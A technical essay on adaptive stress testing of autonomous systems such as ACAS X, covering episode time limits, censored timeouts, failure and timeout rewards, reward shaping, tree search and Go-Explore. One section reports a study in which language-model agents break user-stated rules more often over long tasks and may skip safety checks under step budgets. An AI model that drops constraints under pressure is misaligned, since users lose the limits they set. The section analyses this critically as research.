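Gymnasium's defaults make it easy to get the second row wrong. Its `TimeLimit` layer goes around an environment and counts its steps. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common* documents that this layer ends long episodes by truncating them. The usual command for creating an environment automatically adds it to CartPole, the pole-balancing task. A tester who sets t_max through `TimeLimit` therefore gets an agent that looks for failures at any time, including after the limit.

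To prevent this, the tester can count the steps inside the environment, return `terminated` at t_max, and include the remaining steps in the observation. Gymnasium's `TimeAwareObservation` wrapper adds the current step number instead, which is enough if the limit never changes.

Since `terminated` no longer distinguishes a failure from a timeout, the program has to record the failure indicator separately, as the interface of Lee and colleagues does. The choice of flag doesn't affect their tree search, because the search runs every episode to its end and uses the complete return, but it does affect methods that bootstrap, such as PPO.

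### Choosing the limit

A limit has to leave enough time for the disturbances to build up, the system to react and the consequences to follow. Lee and colleagues allowed 50 steps at one step per second. Collision avoidance systems typically issue advisories 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, and the simulated pilots then take a few seconds to respond. The starting positions in the three-aircraft encounters were chosen so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds without intervention, so a limit of 30 seconds would have ended these episodes before the dangerous part.

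Lee and colleagues describe 11 near mid-air collisions in detail and give the time of each:

| Test | Time of the near mid-air collision (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 36, 48 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 38, 39 |
| ACAS X, with TCAS as the baseline | 40, 40, 45 |
| TCAS, with ACAS X as the baseline | 40, 41, 43, 50 |

With a limit of 40 seconds, five of the 11 collisions would have been timeouts. The last one happened right at the actual limit, in the TCAS encounter where the aircraft passed each other and then turned back. If they had turned slightly more gently, the collision might have come a second or two later, and the simulator would have recorded a timeout.

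These 11 are illustrations from 110 failing paths, so they don't show when the rest failed. But one failure at the limit is a good reason to look further. Testers could continue the timed-out runs for another 30 seconds with random disturbances, which takes much less computation than a new search, and count how many fail soon after the old limit. If many do, the limit is too short.

Testers can also raise the limit until the most likely failure stops becoming more likely. A longer limit can't remove a failure, because a path that fails within 50 steps also fails within 500. For the boat, three steps are almost enough. With unlimited time, the smallest possible sum of squares is 6.75, compared with 6.86 for three steps, so the best path would be only about 5 per cent more likely. If the autopilot corrects only a fifth of the distance, disturbances accumulate for longer. Unlimited time then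 makes the best path about 1.8 times as likely as the best three-step path, and it takes about ten steps to get within 2 per cent of the unlimited result. Both comparisons again leave out the constant factor per step. A real search may not find the better path, because long episodes are harder to search.

The time limit needs extra care when a system learned its behaviour in simulation. The version of Hopper that throws itself forward at step 300 would pass every undisturbed test of 300 steps and fall shortly afterwards. Testers should find out how long the system's training episodes were and make at least some test episodes longer.

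Short episodes also depend more on the initial state. The likelihood that Lee and colleagues maximise covers only the disturbances after the start, so the agent is not penalised for an improbable starting position. In one of their ACAS X failures, the aircraft started out heading away from each other while turning towards each other. Lee and colleagues remark that it is unclear how the aircraft got into those positions, or whether they normally could. An episode that began a minute earlier would have had to produce the positions through likely disturbances. Dividing a long flight into many short episodes saves computation only if the testers have a realistic model of how each one starts.

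### A timeout is a censored observation

A timeout at step 50 shows that the system didn't fail in the first 50 steps of that episode. It might have failed at step 51 or at step 50,000 if the episode had continued. Statisticians call such an observation censored because they know only that the time to failure is longer than 50 steps.

Ignoring the censored episodes can make a system look far worse than it is. Suppose a system has a 0.0001 chance of failing on each step, so that it runs for 10,000 steps on average before it fails. If testers run 10,000 random episodes of up to 50 steps, about 50 will end in a failure, at step 25 or 26 on average. A tester who averaged only these failure times would conclude that the system lasts about 25 steps on average. Dividing the 50 failures by the roughly 499,000 steps in all the episodes gives the correct chance of 0.0001 per step. This calculation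 needs random episodes, because an agent that chooses the disturbances causes failures much more often than they would occur in reality.

With a constant chance p per step, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0001 and one step per second, the probability grows like this:

| Steps | Duration | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 0.5% |
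| 500 | 8 minutes | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 39% |
| 50,000 | 13 hours 53 minutes | 99.3% |

All four rows describe the same system, so a failure probability per episode cannot be interpreted without the length of the episode. If one manufacturer reports 0.5 per cent and another 4.9 per cent, their systems may be equally safe, and the second may have run longer episodes.

The chance of failure often changes from step to step. For the boat, it is 0.27 per cent on the first step, because the boat starts exactly on course, and settles at a little over 0.8 per cent within a few steps. In an aircraft encounter, most of the danger comes around the time when the aircraft pass each other. Once they have separated for good, another 500 steps would add almost nothing to the chance of failure. But short episodes can miss a fault that builds up slowly. A navigation program whose position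 error grew by 1 metre per hour might pass a million 50-second tests and still run a ship aground after a long voyage. More short episodes wouldn't reveal the fault unless some of them started with the error already built up.

### Longer episodes for language models

Researchers have also studied episode length in tests of language models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. These models are usually called agents, but in a stress test they would be the system under test. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) used a benchmark in which a model plans a trip while following rules such as a budget. They extended the tests from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, had another language model check each step, and found that the models followed the rules less often. Compliance fell more for rules the user had stated explicitly than for common-sense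 rules.

Jiang and Tang interpret this as evidence that pressure builds up over a long task and makes models less careful. But in the long version, the models also received no corrective feedback or human help, so an early mistake could go uncorrected and affect everything after it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra steps from the effect of working without correction.

Even with the same feedback, a lower pass rate on longer tasks wouldn't prove that the models became less careful. If a model has a constant 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule on each step, it breaks at least one in 14 per cent of 15-step tasks and in 39 per cent of 50-step tasks. If a single violation fails the whole task, the pass rate will therefore fall with length even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. To detect a real decline, testers would have to compare the violation rate at step 50 with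 the rate at step 10, on similar work and with the same feedback.

Jiang and Tang's main experiments avoid this problem by averaging the share of rules kept over all the steps. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's average fell from 0.711 to 0.545. But these experiments varied the conflict between the rules and the goal, not the number of steps, so they don't show the effect of length either.

Jiang and Tang also list strict time limits and step budgets among the sources of pressure, because a model that is short of steps may skip safety checks to finish the task. This can happen only if the model has information about the limit. If the real task has a deadline, the system under test should be given it. If t_max exists just because the testers have to stop somewhere, only the search agent should be given it. Otherwise, the test may produce failures that would never occur in normal use.

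## Rewards for the two ways an episode can end

A failure and a timeout both end an episode, but the testers are looking for failures, and the agent can learn this only from its rewards. Lee and colleagues derive their reward from the result they want, the most likely path to a failure. They write it as an optimisation problem with a condition:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ ∈ E

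Here n is the number of steps in the episode and E is the set of failure states. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards and has no place for a separate condition, so Lee and colleagues turn the condition into a reward at the end of the episode:

| Situation | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The episode has ended in a failure | R_E, a constant of zero or more |
| The episode has ended in a timeout | −d, where d is the miss distance |
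| The episode is still running | log p(x \| s), the log-likelihood of the disturbance |

Testers who have no measure of miss distance can use a large fixed penalty instead.

### Why the rewards are logarithms

Rewards add up over an episode, so logarithms are used to turn the product of the disturbances' likelihoods into a sum, because log(ab) = log a + log b. On the boat, disturbances of 1, 2 and 2 have likelihoods of about 0.242, 0.054 and 0.054, which multiply to 0.00071. Their logarithms add up to −7.26, the logarithm of that product.

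The most likely three-step failure, with pushes of 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29, has a sum of −6.19. The difference of 1.07 makes this path e^1.07, or about 2.9, times as likely. A logarithm rises with its argument, so the path with the higher sum also has the higher product. Each failing path earns the same R_E, so R_E does not change their order.

This works only with a discount factor γ of 1, which is why Lee and colleagues used that value. Koren and Kochenderfer trained their crosswalk networks with γ = 0.99 on episodes of up to 50 steps. At that rate the fiftieth disturbance counts 0.99⁴⁹, or 0.61, times as much as the first, so unlikely disturbances are penalized less if they come late.

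Suppose that two failing paths of 50 steps are calm except for one disturbance each. One has a disturbance of 3 standard deviations on the first step, which lowers either sum, discounted or undiscounted, by 4.5. The other has a disturbance of 3.5 standard deviations on the last step, which lowers the undiscounted sum by 6.1 but the discounted sum by only 3.7. An agent trained on the discounted sum therefore prefers the second path, although it is about five times less likely. Testers who need discounting to make training more stable can still rank the failures afterwards by their undiscounted sums, but the search will already have favored less likely paths.

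### The gap in the derivation

Lee and colleagues also try to show that maximising the return solves the original problem. In the last line of their derivation, they replace the sum of logarithms with the product of likelihoods and leave R_E and −d unchanged. They justify this by saying that the logarithm is convex, but it is concave, and the relevant property is that it is increasing.

Even so, the last line doesn't follow from the one before it. Both expressions rank failing paths in the same order, but they can rank a failing path and a timeout differently, because taking logarithms changes the size of the likelihood term relative to the miss distance.

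The boat with a limit of three steps and R_E = 0 is a counterexample. If the return used the product, the best failure would score 0.0044. The best timeouts end just short of the limit, with almost no miss distance, and score at most 0.0021, so the agent would choose to fail. With the sum of logarithms, the best failure scores −5.42 and the best timeout −5.10, so the agent would choose not to fail. (These and the later figures for the boat are hand calculations from its formulas, not published results.)

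The method survives this gap because Lee and colleagues add a requirement: the difference between R_E and −d must be "sufficiently large".

### How large is large enough

The best failure in the example is a single push of 3. The best timeout has pushes of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which take the boat to 1.31. Its log-likelihoods add up to −3.41, and subtracting the miss distance of 1.69 gives a total of −5.10. The agent therefore moves the boat a little closer to the limit to reduce the penalty but doesn't cause a failure, because a failure would lower the log-likelihood by more than it would reduce the miss distance. R_E has to exceed 0.32 to make the failure worthwhile.

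The threshold changes with the time limit:

| Time limit | Best failure, with R_E = 0 | Best timeout | R_E must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | −5.42 | −3.42 | 2.00 |
| 2 steps | −5.42 | −4.21 | 1.21 |
| 3 steps | −5.42 | −5.10 | 0.32 |
| 4 steps | −5.42 | −6.01 | any value works |

Even a calm step has a reward of −0.92, so a longer time limit lowers the total reward of an episode that times out. A failure on the first step avoids all later penalties. With a limit of four steps or more, such a failure gives a higher total reward than timing out, even without a bonus for failure.

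Moss and colleagues note that testers generally set R_E to 0. The miss distance d then has to provide the whole difference in reward between a failure and a timeout, and d is smallest for near misses, the timeouts most likely to score as well as a failure. Whether this works depends partly on the unit of distance. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so the penalty for a timeout is at least 100 if d is in feet. If d is in nautical miles, the penalty for a separation of 100 feet is less than 0.02.

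Other testers penalise timeouts very heavily. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) did this in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, where they tested a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They wanted the agent to find a failure before it looked for a more likely one.

The exact threshold depends on the likelihood of the best failure, which is unknown before the search. The tree search of Lee and colleagues outputs the path with the highest return, so if R_E is too small, it can output a timeout even after finding failures. A simple precaution is to store the most likely failing path separately, regardless of the timeouts' returns.

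Several published rewards include an infinite penalty for episodes that reach the time limit without a failure, but programs need a large finite penalty instead. Tree search estimates the value of a disturbance by averaging the returns of the episodes that used it, so a single timeout would keep that average at minus infinity even if the next hundred episodes ended in failure.

### A fixed penalty for timeouts

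Koren and colleagues write the reward in a form that makes the penalty explicit:

| Situation | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | 0 |
| Timeout | −α − β·f(s) |
| Any other step | −g(x) − η·h(s) |

The constant α is the penalty for any timeout, and f(s) is an optional measure of the distance to a failure, weighted by β. The function g(x) is the penalty for a disturbance, and h(s) is an optional hint given at every step, weighted by η.

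The cart-pole example uses α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, and f is the normalised distance between the final state and the failure states. With these constants, the penalty for a timeout on the boat would be larger than the penalty for a failure caused by a single push of 140 standard deviations. The agent can therefore start with an extremely unlikely failure and then search for more likely ones.

The formula has a sign error. Koren and colleagues recommend making g proportional to log p(x), and for the cart they set it to the logarithm of the density. Because the formula subtracts g, less likely disturbances then earn higher rewards. On the boat, a calm step would earn 0.92 and a push of 10 would earn 50.9, so the agent would look for the least likely failure. For the reward to favor more likely failures, g must be the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x). Julian and colleagues print the step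 reward correctly, as log p.

The crosswalk constants have a different sign problem. Koren and colleagues give them as α = −100,000 and β = −10,000, which would reward the agent for every timeout. The experiments produced plausible collisions, so the code presumably used the intended signs, but anyone who copies the formulas should check the signs.

For the crosswalk, g is the Mahalanobis distance, which generalizes the number of standard deviations from the average to several variables. Here the minus sign is correct, but the distance isn't squared, whereas the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance. As a result, the failure with the highest reward can differ from the most likely one. To make the boat fail in exactly two steps, the most likely pushes are 1.2 and 2.4, with a total distance of 3.6. A calm step followed by a push of 3 has a total distance of 3,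 so it gets a higher reward, although it is about 2.5 times less likely.

An agent with this reward tends to concentrate its disturbances in a few steps. The crosswalk scores of Koren and Kochenderfer are sums of such distances, so a score closer to zero usually means a more likely collision. Summing half the squared distances instead would rank paths of the same length correctly by likelihood, as long as the spread of the disturbances doesn't depend on the state.

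### Comparing failures of different lengths

So far, the boat's best failure has always been a single push of 3, because the constant 1/√(2π) in the normal density lowers the total reward with every extra step. That constant depends on the unit used to measure the push.

A probability density is a probability per unit. If the boat's position is in metres, calm water has a density of 0.40 per metre. In units of ten metres, the same disturbance has a density of 4.0 per unit, because each unit covers ten times as much. The logarithm rises by 2.30, so a calm step now earns 1.38 instead of costing 0.92. The boat and the waves haven't changed, but the order of the failures has:

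| Best failure in exactly | Log density, metres | Log density, units of ten metres | Without the constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | −5.42 | −3.12 | −4.50 |
| 2 steps | −5.44 | −0.83 | −3.60 |
| 3 steps | −6.19 | +0.72 | −3.43 |

Changing the unit from metres to tens of metres makes the slowest failure score highest instead of the fastest. With a limit of 50 steps, the agent would then wait until the last step to cause a failure. Timeouts also become more attractive, because each calm step earns 1.38. The best timeout would score 68.9 and the best failure 65.8, so the bonus R_E would have to exceed 3.1 for failure to score higher, whereas no bonus is necessary in metres. Converting one disturbance from feet to metres has a similar but smaller effect, adding 1.19 to the reward for every step.

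Published results are open to this problem too. In the taxiway test, the aircraft's network receives one image per second, and the agent chooses δ, the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 10 metres from the centre line. Julian and colleagues compare the log-likelihoods of failures that took between 11 and 46 steps. In four of these, every disturbance had the same strength, so anyone can recalculate the scores. The published values fit a standard deviation of 0.01, with δ expressed in multiples of it. The last two columns below are recalculations that don't appear in the paper:

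| Strength δ | Steps | Published log-likelihood | Same path, δ on the pixel scale | Without the constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −88.0 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −128.6 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −100.9 |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −101.9 |

The short path with strong disturbances is the most likely failure in the published column, but on the pixel scale the 26-step path with weaker disturbances is the most likely by a wide margin. The four failures come from separate searches, each with its own maximum strength, but the same choice would arise in a single search that allowed all of these strengths.

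The problem disappears if all paths have the same length, because changing the unit then adds the same amount to every score. For example, the flight plans of Moss and colleagues always have 12 waypoints, so their log-likelihoods are comparable. If failures occur at different times, testers can report the best failure for each length.

Another solution is to divide each density by the highest density possible in that state. For the boat, the logarithm of this ratio is −x²/2, which gives the column without the constant. The unit cancels, and a calm step adds zero to the score, so a short path has the same score as if calm weather had followed it until the time limit.

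This score also makes R_E easier to choose. No timeout can score above 0, so one known failure is enough to set R_E. For example, if the search has found the single push of 3, which scores −4.5, any R_E above 4.5 is large enough.

The ratio still depends on which quantity the tester chooses as the disturbance. If the spread of the disturbances depends on the state, dividing by the highest density also removes real differences in likelihood between calm and rough conditions.

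Disturbances with real probabilities, such as a sensor that either delivers a reading or misses it, don't need correction, because each probability is at most 1 and has no unit. But dividing a continuous disturbance into bins and using each bin's probability brings the problem back, because narrower bins make every step less probable.

### Guidance before the first failure

Until the agent has caused a failure, the log-likelihoods only discourage it from pushing the boat, because each push lowers the reward at once and any benefit comes later. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so rewarding likely ones may lead the agent away from failures.

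In an easy version of the crosswalk test, the penalty for a timeout grew with the car's final distance from the pedestrian. Tree search and a neural network both found collisions quickly in this version, where even average disturbances led to one. In a harder version without the distance penalty, tree search still found collisions, but the network found none in 100 rounds of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the pedestrian also started 2 metres further away in the harder version.

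The miss distance in the reward of Lee and colleagues provides this kind of guidance without affecting which failure is best, because it applies only to episodes that time out. Its scale still matters for the search. Moss and colleagues multiplied their miss distance by 100 to bring it into the range of the log-likelihoods, which would otherwise have outweighed it.

Giving a hint at every step, like h(s) above, is riskier. Suppose the agent earns a bonus equal to |y| after every step that doesn't end the episode. With a limit of 50 steps, it can push the boat to 2.9, hold it there with a push of 1.45 per step, and cause the failure on the last step. This path scores about +40, compared with −5.42 for the single push of 3. The search would then return a sequence of 50 strong pushes, which is far less likely than one push of 3.

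Sometimes testers want this effect. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested driving software on a simulated motorway, where the agent chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest cars. Realistic probabilities for every combination of manoeuvres were hard to obtain, so they replaced the log-likelihood with a score for how dangerous each moment looks, based on both a classifier trained on human judgements and a measure of the distance to the car ahead.

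In one of two starting situations, the median share of time steps that broke the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules was 32 per cent, up from 21 per cent with the distance measure alone. The failures contained more dangerous driving, but the search no longer looked for the most likely failures.

### Shaping that leaves the best failure unchanged

Potential-based shaping gives the agent feedback at every step without rewarding it for staying near the limit. The tester assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. If γ = 1, an agent that moves to a state with higher potential and back gains nothing from the added term. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem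 with its conditions.

Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, use reward shaping in adaptive stress testing as a first step towards sampling many failures. Their agent receives the log-likelihood, a bonus for a failure, and a shaping term proportional to d(s) − d(s′), the reduction in the distance to a failure. For disturbances of 1, 2 and 2, the boat's distance falls from 3 to 2, then 0.5, then 0. The shaping rewards are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the starting distance of 3. This total is the same for every path from that start to a failure, so shaping doesn't change how the failures rank by total reward.

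An episode that times out earns a total reward of the starting distance minus the final distance. Apart from the constant 3, this is the same as the reward of Lee and colleagues, but the penalty for miss distance is spread over the steps instead of applied all at the end. The agent therefore learns after each push whether it helped.

It also means the bonus must meet the same condition as before. Lipkis and Agogino state that replacing the constraint with these rewards doesn't change the theoretical optimum. But on the boat with a three-step limit and no bonus, the best failure scores −2.42 and the best timeout scores −2.10, so the claim is correct for this example only if the bonus exceeds 0.32.

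The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee for episodes depends on how they end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. The leftover potential can distort the result, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes that the agent can influence it by choosing where the episode ends. The usual remedy, from Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero in every final state, including those at a time limit.

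That remedy has a drawback for a stress test. If timeouts also have a potential of zero, the agent loses on the last step whatever it gained by approaching the limit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that in tasks where only reaching the goal earns a reward, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return. For the boat, a completely calm timeout would become the timeout with the highest return, and the failure bonus would have to exceed 2.66 instead of 0.32.

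Stress testers don't need the full guarantee, because the order of the timeouts doesn't matter to them. It is enough that all failure states have the same potential, that no timeout has a higher one, and that the bonus is large enough for the best failure to score higher than the best timeout before shaping is added. A miss distance that is 0 at every failure and positive elsewhere meets the conditions on the potential. A miss distance that becomes negative for severe failures, like that of Moss and colleagues, doesn't meet them, because a severe failure would then earn more shaping reward than a mild one.

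The potential may also depend on time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the guarantee to potentials of the form Φ(s, t) in 2012. This suits tests with a time limit, because a boat 2 metres from failure is more likely to fail with ten steps left than with one.

The shaping term must use the same discount factor as training. Lipkis and Agogino's term, d(s) − d(s′), is right for γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, it has to be d(s) − 0.99·d(s′). Otherwise the terms no longer cancel, and the agent earns extra reward for approaching a failure early, even if a later approach would be more likely.

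## Search methods and the length of the episode

Even when the reward ranks failures correctly, the agent still has to find one, which usually gets harder as episodes get longer. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible disturbance sequences. The agent also has less to learn from. If the reward doesn't include a miss distance, a timeout after 100 steps doesn't show which disturbances brought the system closer to a failure. Researchers call these hard-exploration problems. The best-known example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to complete several tasks without earning any points before reaching the next level.

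Shorter time steps cause the same difficulty, even if the episode covers the same amount of simulated time. Suppose that a collision requires a pedestrian's average acceleration over one second to be at least 0.75, where a single random draw has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With ten draws per second, this happens about once in 113 tries. With 20 draws, it happens about once in 2,500 tries, because more of the draws cancel out. (This assumes that the tester doesn't widen the distribution to compensate.)

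### Tree search over seeds

Lee and colleagues search with a version of Monte Carlo tree search that needs only resets, steps and seeds. The root of the tree is the initial state, each branch is a seed, and each node represents the sequence of seeds that leads to it. Every iteration runs one complete episode:

1. Selection: the search resets the simulator and moves down the tree from the root, choosing a seed at each node and stepping the simulator with it.
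2. Progressive widening: at each node, a rule determines whether the search draws a new random seed or reuses one it has already tried there.
3. Expansion: when the episode reaches a sequence of seeds that isn't in the tree, the search adds one node for it.
4. Rollout: from that node to the end of the episode, the search draws every seed at random, so this part is ordinary simulation.
5. Update: for every seed it used inside the tree, the search updates Q, the average total reward from that step to the end.
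6. Storing the best path: if the episode's return is the highest so far, the search saves its seeds. The best path often comes from a rollout, and the tree itself doesn't record rollouts.

Progressive widening is necessary because there are so many seeds that the search could try a new one on every visit and never return to a promising one. With progressive widening, the search adds a seed to a node only if the node has fewer than k·N^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which gives a node 4 seeds after 10 visits, about 25 after 100 and about 320 after 2,000.

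When the search reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that seed at that node. The square root is larger for seeds with few tries, and c sets how much this matters. For example, suppose a node has 20 visits, 15 to a seed with an average of −6 and 5 to a seed with an average of −8. With c = 1, the scores are −5.6 and −7.2, so the search repeats the better seed. With c = 10, they are −1.5 and −0.3, so it tries the other one again. A suitable c depends on the scale of the returns. Lee and colleagues used 100.

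The computing time grows in proportion to

N_loop · (T_init + N_steps · T_step)

where N_loop is the number of episodes, N_steps is their average length, and T_init and T_step are the times for one reset and one step. If a reset takes 2 seconds and a step takes 0.1 seconds, 2,000 episodes of 50 steps take 3.9 hours, and 2,000 episodes of 100 steps take 6.7 hours.

The number of episodes needed to find a failure also tends to grow with episode length, but the formula doesn't give this number. Tree search with progressive widening approaches the best solution as the number of iterations increases, but this guarantee doesn't bound how many iterations are needed. After 2,000 episodes, the search has tried about 320 seeds at the root, with an average of about six visits each, and a seed with six visits has had only two different seeds tried after it. The search goes deeper in promising branches,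 but in most of the tree it has explored only the first few of the 50 steps and chosen the seeds for the rest at random.

### Near mid-air collisions in the ACAS X tests

Lee and colleagues ran this search on 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 iterations each, they found a near mid-air collision in 25. They tested the same development version of ACAS X in both sets, so the rates don't describe the finished system.

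The two rates also don't show how much a third aircraft adds to the danger. The two-aircraft encounters started from positions drawn from a statistical model of real traffic. In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started equally spaced on a circle and all flew towards its centre.

Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random sampling by repeating the two-aircraft test with a limit on computing time instead of iterations. Both methods ran on the same laptop. Limiting the time is fairer to random sampling, because tree search also spends time maintaining its tree. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit increased, while random sampling found none at any limit tested.

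This comparison fixed the starting positions, which makes random sampling look weaker than it is when testers can vary them. Random sampling can then find failures by drawing a dangerous start, whereas the tree search had to find a failure from each start it was given. Lee and colleagues cite a study of about six million random encounters in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later version of ACAS X. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters, as many as the episodes in the 100 searches, would include about 35 near mid-air collisions. This is only a rough guide, because the software and some of the assumptions may differ.

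### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. In the crosswalk test of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, the network receives the state and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws the disturbance. After a batch of simulation, the training program calculates the advantage of each disturbance it tried:

A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s)

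Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, x) is the expected return if the agent first chooses x and then follows that policy. The program changes the network to make disturbances with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change because one bad batch could otherwise ruin the policy.

Because a network can generalise between similar states, it may need less simulation than tree search. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues report that their network needed less than 1 per cent as many calls to Step as tree search. Their own figures support this for only two of the three versions of the crosswalk:

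| Starting position | Tree search, published count | Tree search, average per run | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 4.91 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 16.1 million | 1 million |

In the middle row, the network needed 43 per cent of the published count. Each published count is the average over 100 runs, multiplied by 100, which Koren, Alsaif and colleagues chose to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Compared with a single average run, the network needed 16 per cent as many calls in the first row, 6 per cent as many in the last and 43 times as many in the middle. Random rollouts find a collision quickly in the middle row's version because a pedestrian who keeps walking is likely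 to be hit.

The counts also measure different things, because tree search is counted only up to the first collision, while the network is counted until its training settles on a solution. The network's advantage in the two harder versions is therefore probably larger than the single-run figures show.

Without a miss distance, the rewards for likely disturbances can lead the network away from failures, and each round of training then makes failures even rarer in the next batch.

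### Go-Explore

Koren and Kochenderfer tried to solve this problem with Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge. The algorithm keeps a pool of places it has reached, called cells. In each iteration, it picks a cell, returns to it, and explores from there with random actions. It adds every new cell it reaches to the pool. If it reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter path, it replaces the stored entry for that cell.

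The original algorithm identifies each cell by a compressed version of the simulator's state and can use that state to return to the cell. To work with a closed simulator, Koren and Kochenderfer instead identify a cell by the time step and a rounded version of the last disturbance. They store the list of disturbances that led to each cell and replay it to return there.

These cells can merge very different situations. Disturbances of 2 and then 0 move the boat to position 1, while two disturbances of 0 leave it at position 0. Both sequences end with a 0 at step two, so they share a cell. If the score is the likelihood so far, Go-Explore keeps the sequence of two 0s and discards the one that brought the boat closer to a failure.

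The search is more likely to select cells that have a high estimated value or that it has rarely used. With the published settings, a cell that it has seen once and never selected is about 4.3 times as likely to be selected as one of equal value that it has seen and selected 100 times. The value estimate follows the best continuation found so far, whereas tree search averages over all continuations, so a single good one may hardly affect tree search's estimate. The selection formula as printed works only with positive values, but the intended rewards are zero or negative, so a program has to shift them first.

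Koren and Kochenderfer compared three methods on three versions of the crosswalk, with 100 iterations for each method:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for final distance | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's distance from the middle of the lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Number and length of steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Neural network | most likely failure | none found | none found |
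| Tree search | failure found | most likely failure | none found |
| Go-Explore | least likely failure | less likely failure | failure found |

The medium and hard versions cover the same five seconds from the same start. Doubling the number of steps kept tree search from finding a collision within 100 iterations, although it might have found one with more iterations.

How the two methods store their progress helps explain the difference. Tree search adds one node per episode, so it takes many episodes to build a branch that reaches step 80. Go-Explore can add a cell for every step of an episode, so it can start exploring from step 80 as early as its second episode. It then has to find a good sequence for only the last 20 steps.

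Go-Explore is less effective at finding more probable failures. In the easy version, it improved little after finding its first failure. Both Go-Explore and the tree search drew their random disturbances uniformly from the allowed range, which makes extreme disturbances as common as mild ones.

### Working backwards from a known failure

The backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen introduced in 2018 for Montezuma's Revenge, starts from one successful example. In a stress test, the example is a path to a failure. The algorithm first trains a neural network on episodes that begin on this path, a few steps before the failure. Once the network does at least as well as the example from there, the starting point moves earlier. Training continues until the episodes begin at the normal initial state.

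The boat's failure with pushes of 1, 2 and 2 shows how this can improve a path. The table assumes that the agent finds the cheapest way to reach a failure from each starting point without changing the number of steps:

| Start of the episode | Whole path after training | Sum of squared pushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known failure, before training | 1, 2, 2 | 9.00 |
| One step from the end, at y = 2.5 | 1, 2, 1.75 | 8.06 |
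| Two steps from the end, at y = 1 | 1, 1.1, 2.2 | 7.05 |
| Initial state, at y = 0 | 0.57, 1.14, 2.29 | 6.86 |

The final path is the most likely three-step failure. At each stage, the agent only has to learn one new step well, because it has already practised the rest. But the search stays near the known failure, so it can miss a more likely failure that develops differently.

Koren and Kochenderfer applied the backward algorithm to every failure from their crosswalk comparison. They trained for a small, fixed number of rounds at each starting point so they would know the total effort in advance. The algorithm made all the failures more likely. In the easy version, the improved paths from tree search and the neural network scored very close to 0, the best possible score.

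Part of this improvement may come from extra simulation. The backward algorithm ran for another 100 iterations, with batches ten times as large as those of the original searches. A fair test would give the original searches the same additional computing time.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

A failure found in a simple simulator can also serve as the example for training in a more detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested this in a crosswalk scenario, using pairs of simulators that differed in one respect. They started training ten steps before the end of the failure and moved the start back four steps whenever a batch contained a failure. If they had to move it back five times in a row without finding a failure, they rejected the example as a product of the simpler simulator's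 inaccuracy.

The table gives the number of simulation steps before the first failure. "Direct search" means training a network only in the simulator that needs more compute. In the column "with earlier network", the backward algorithm started with the network already trained in the simulator that needs less compute.

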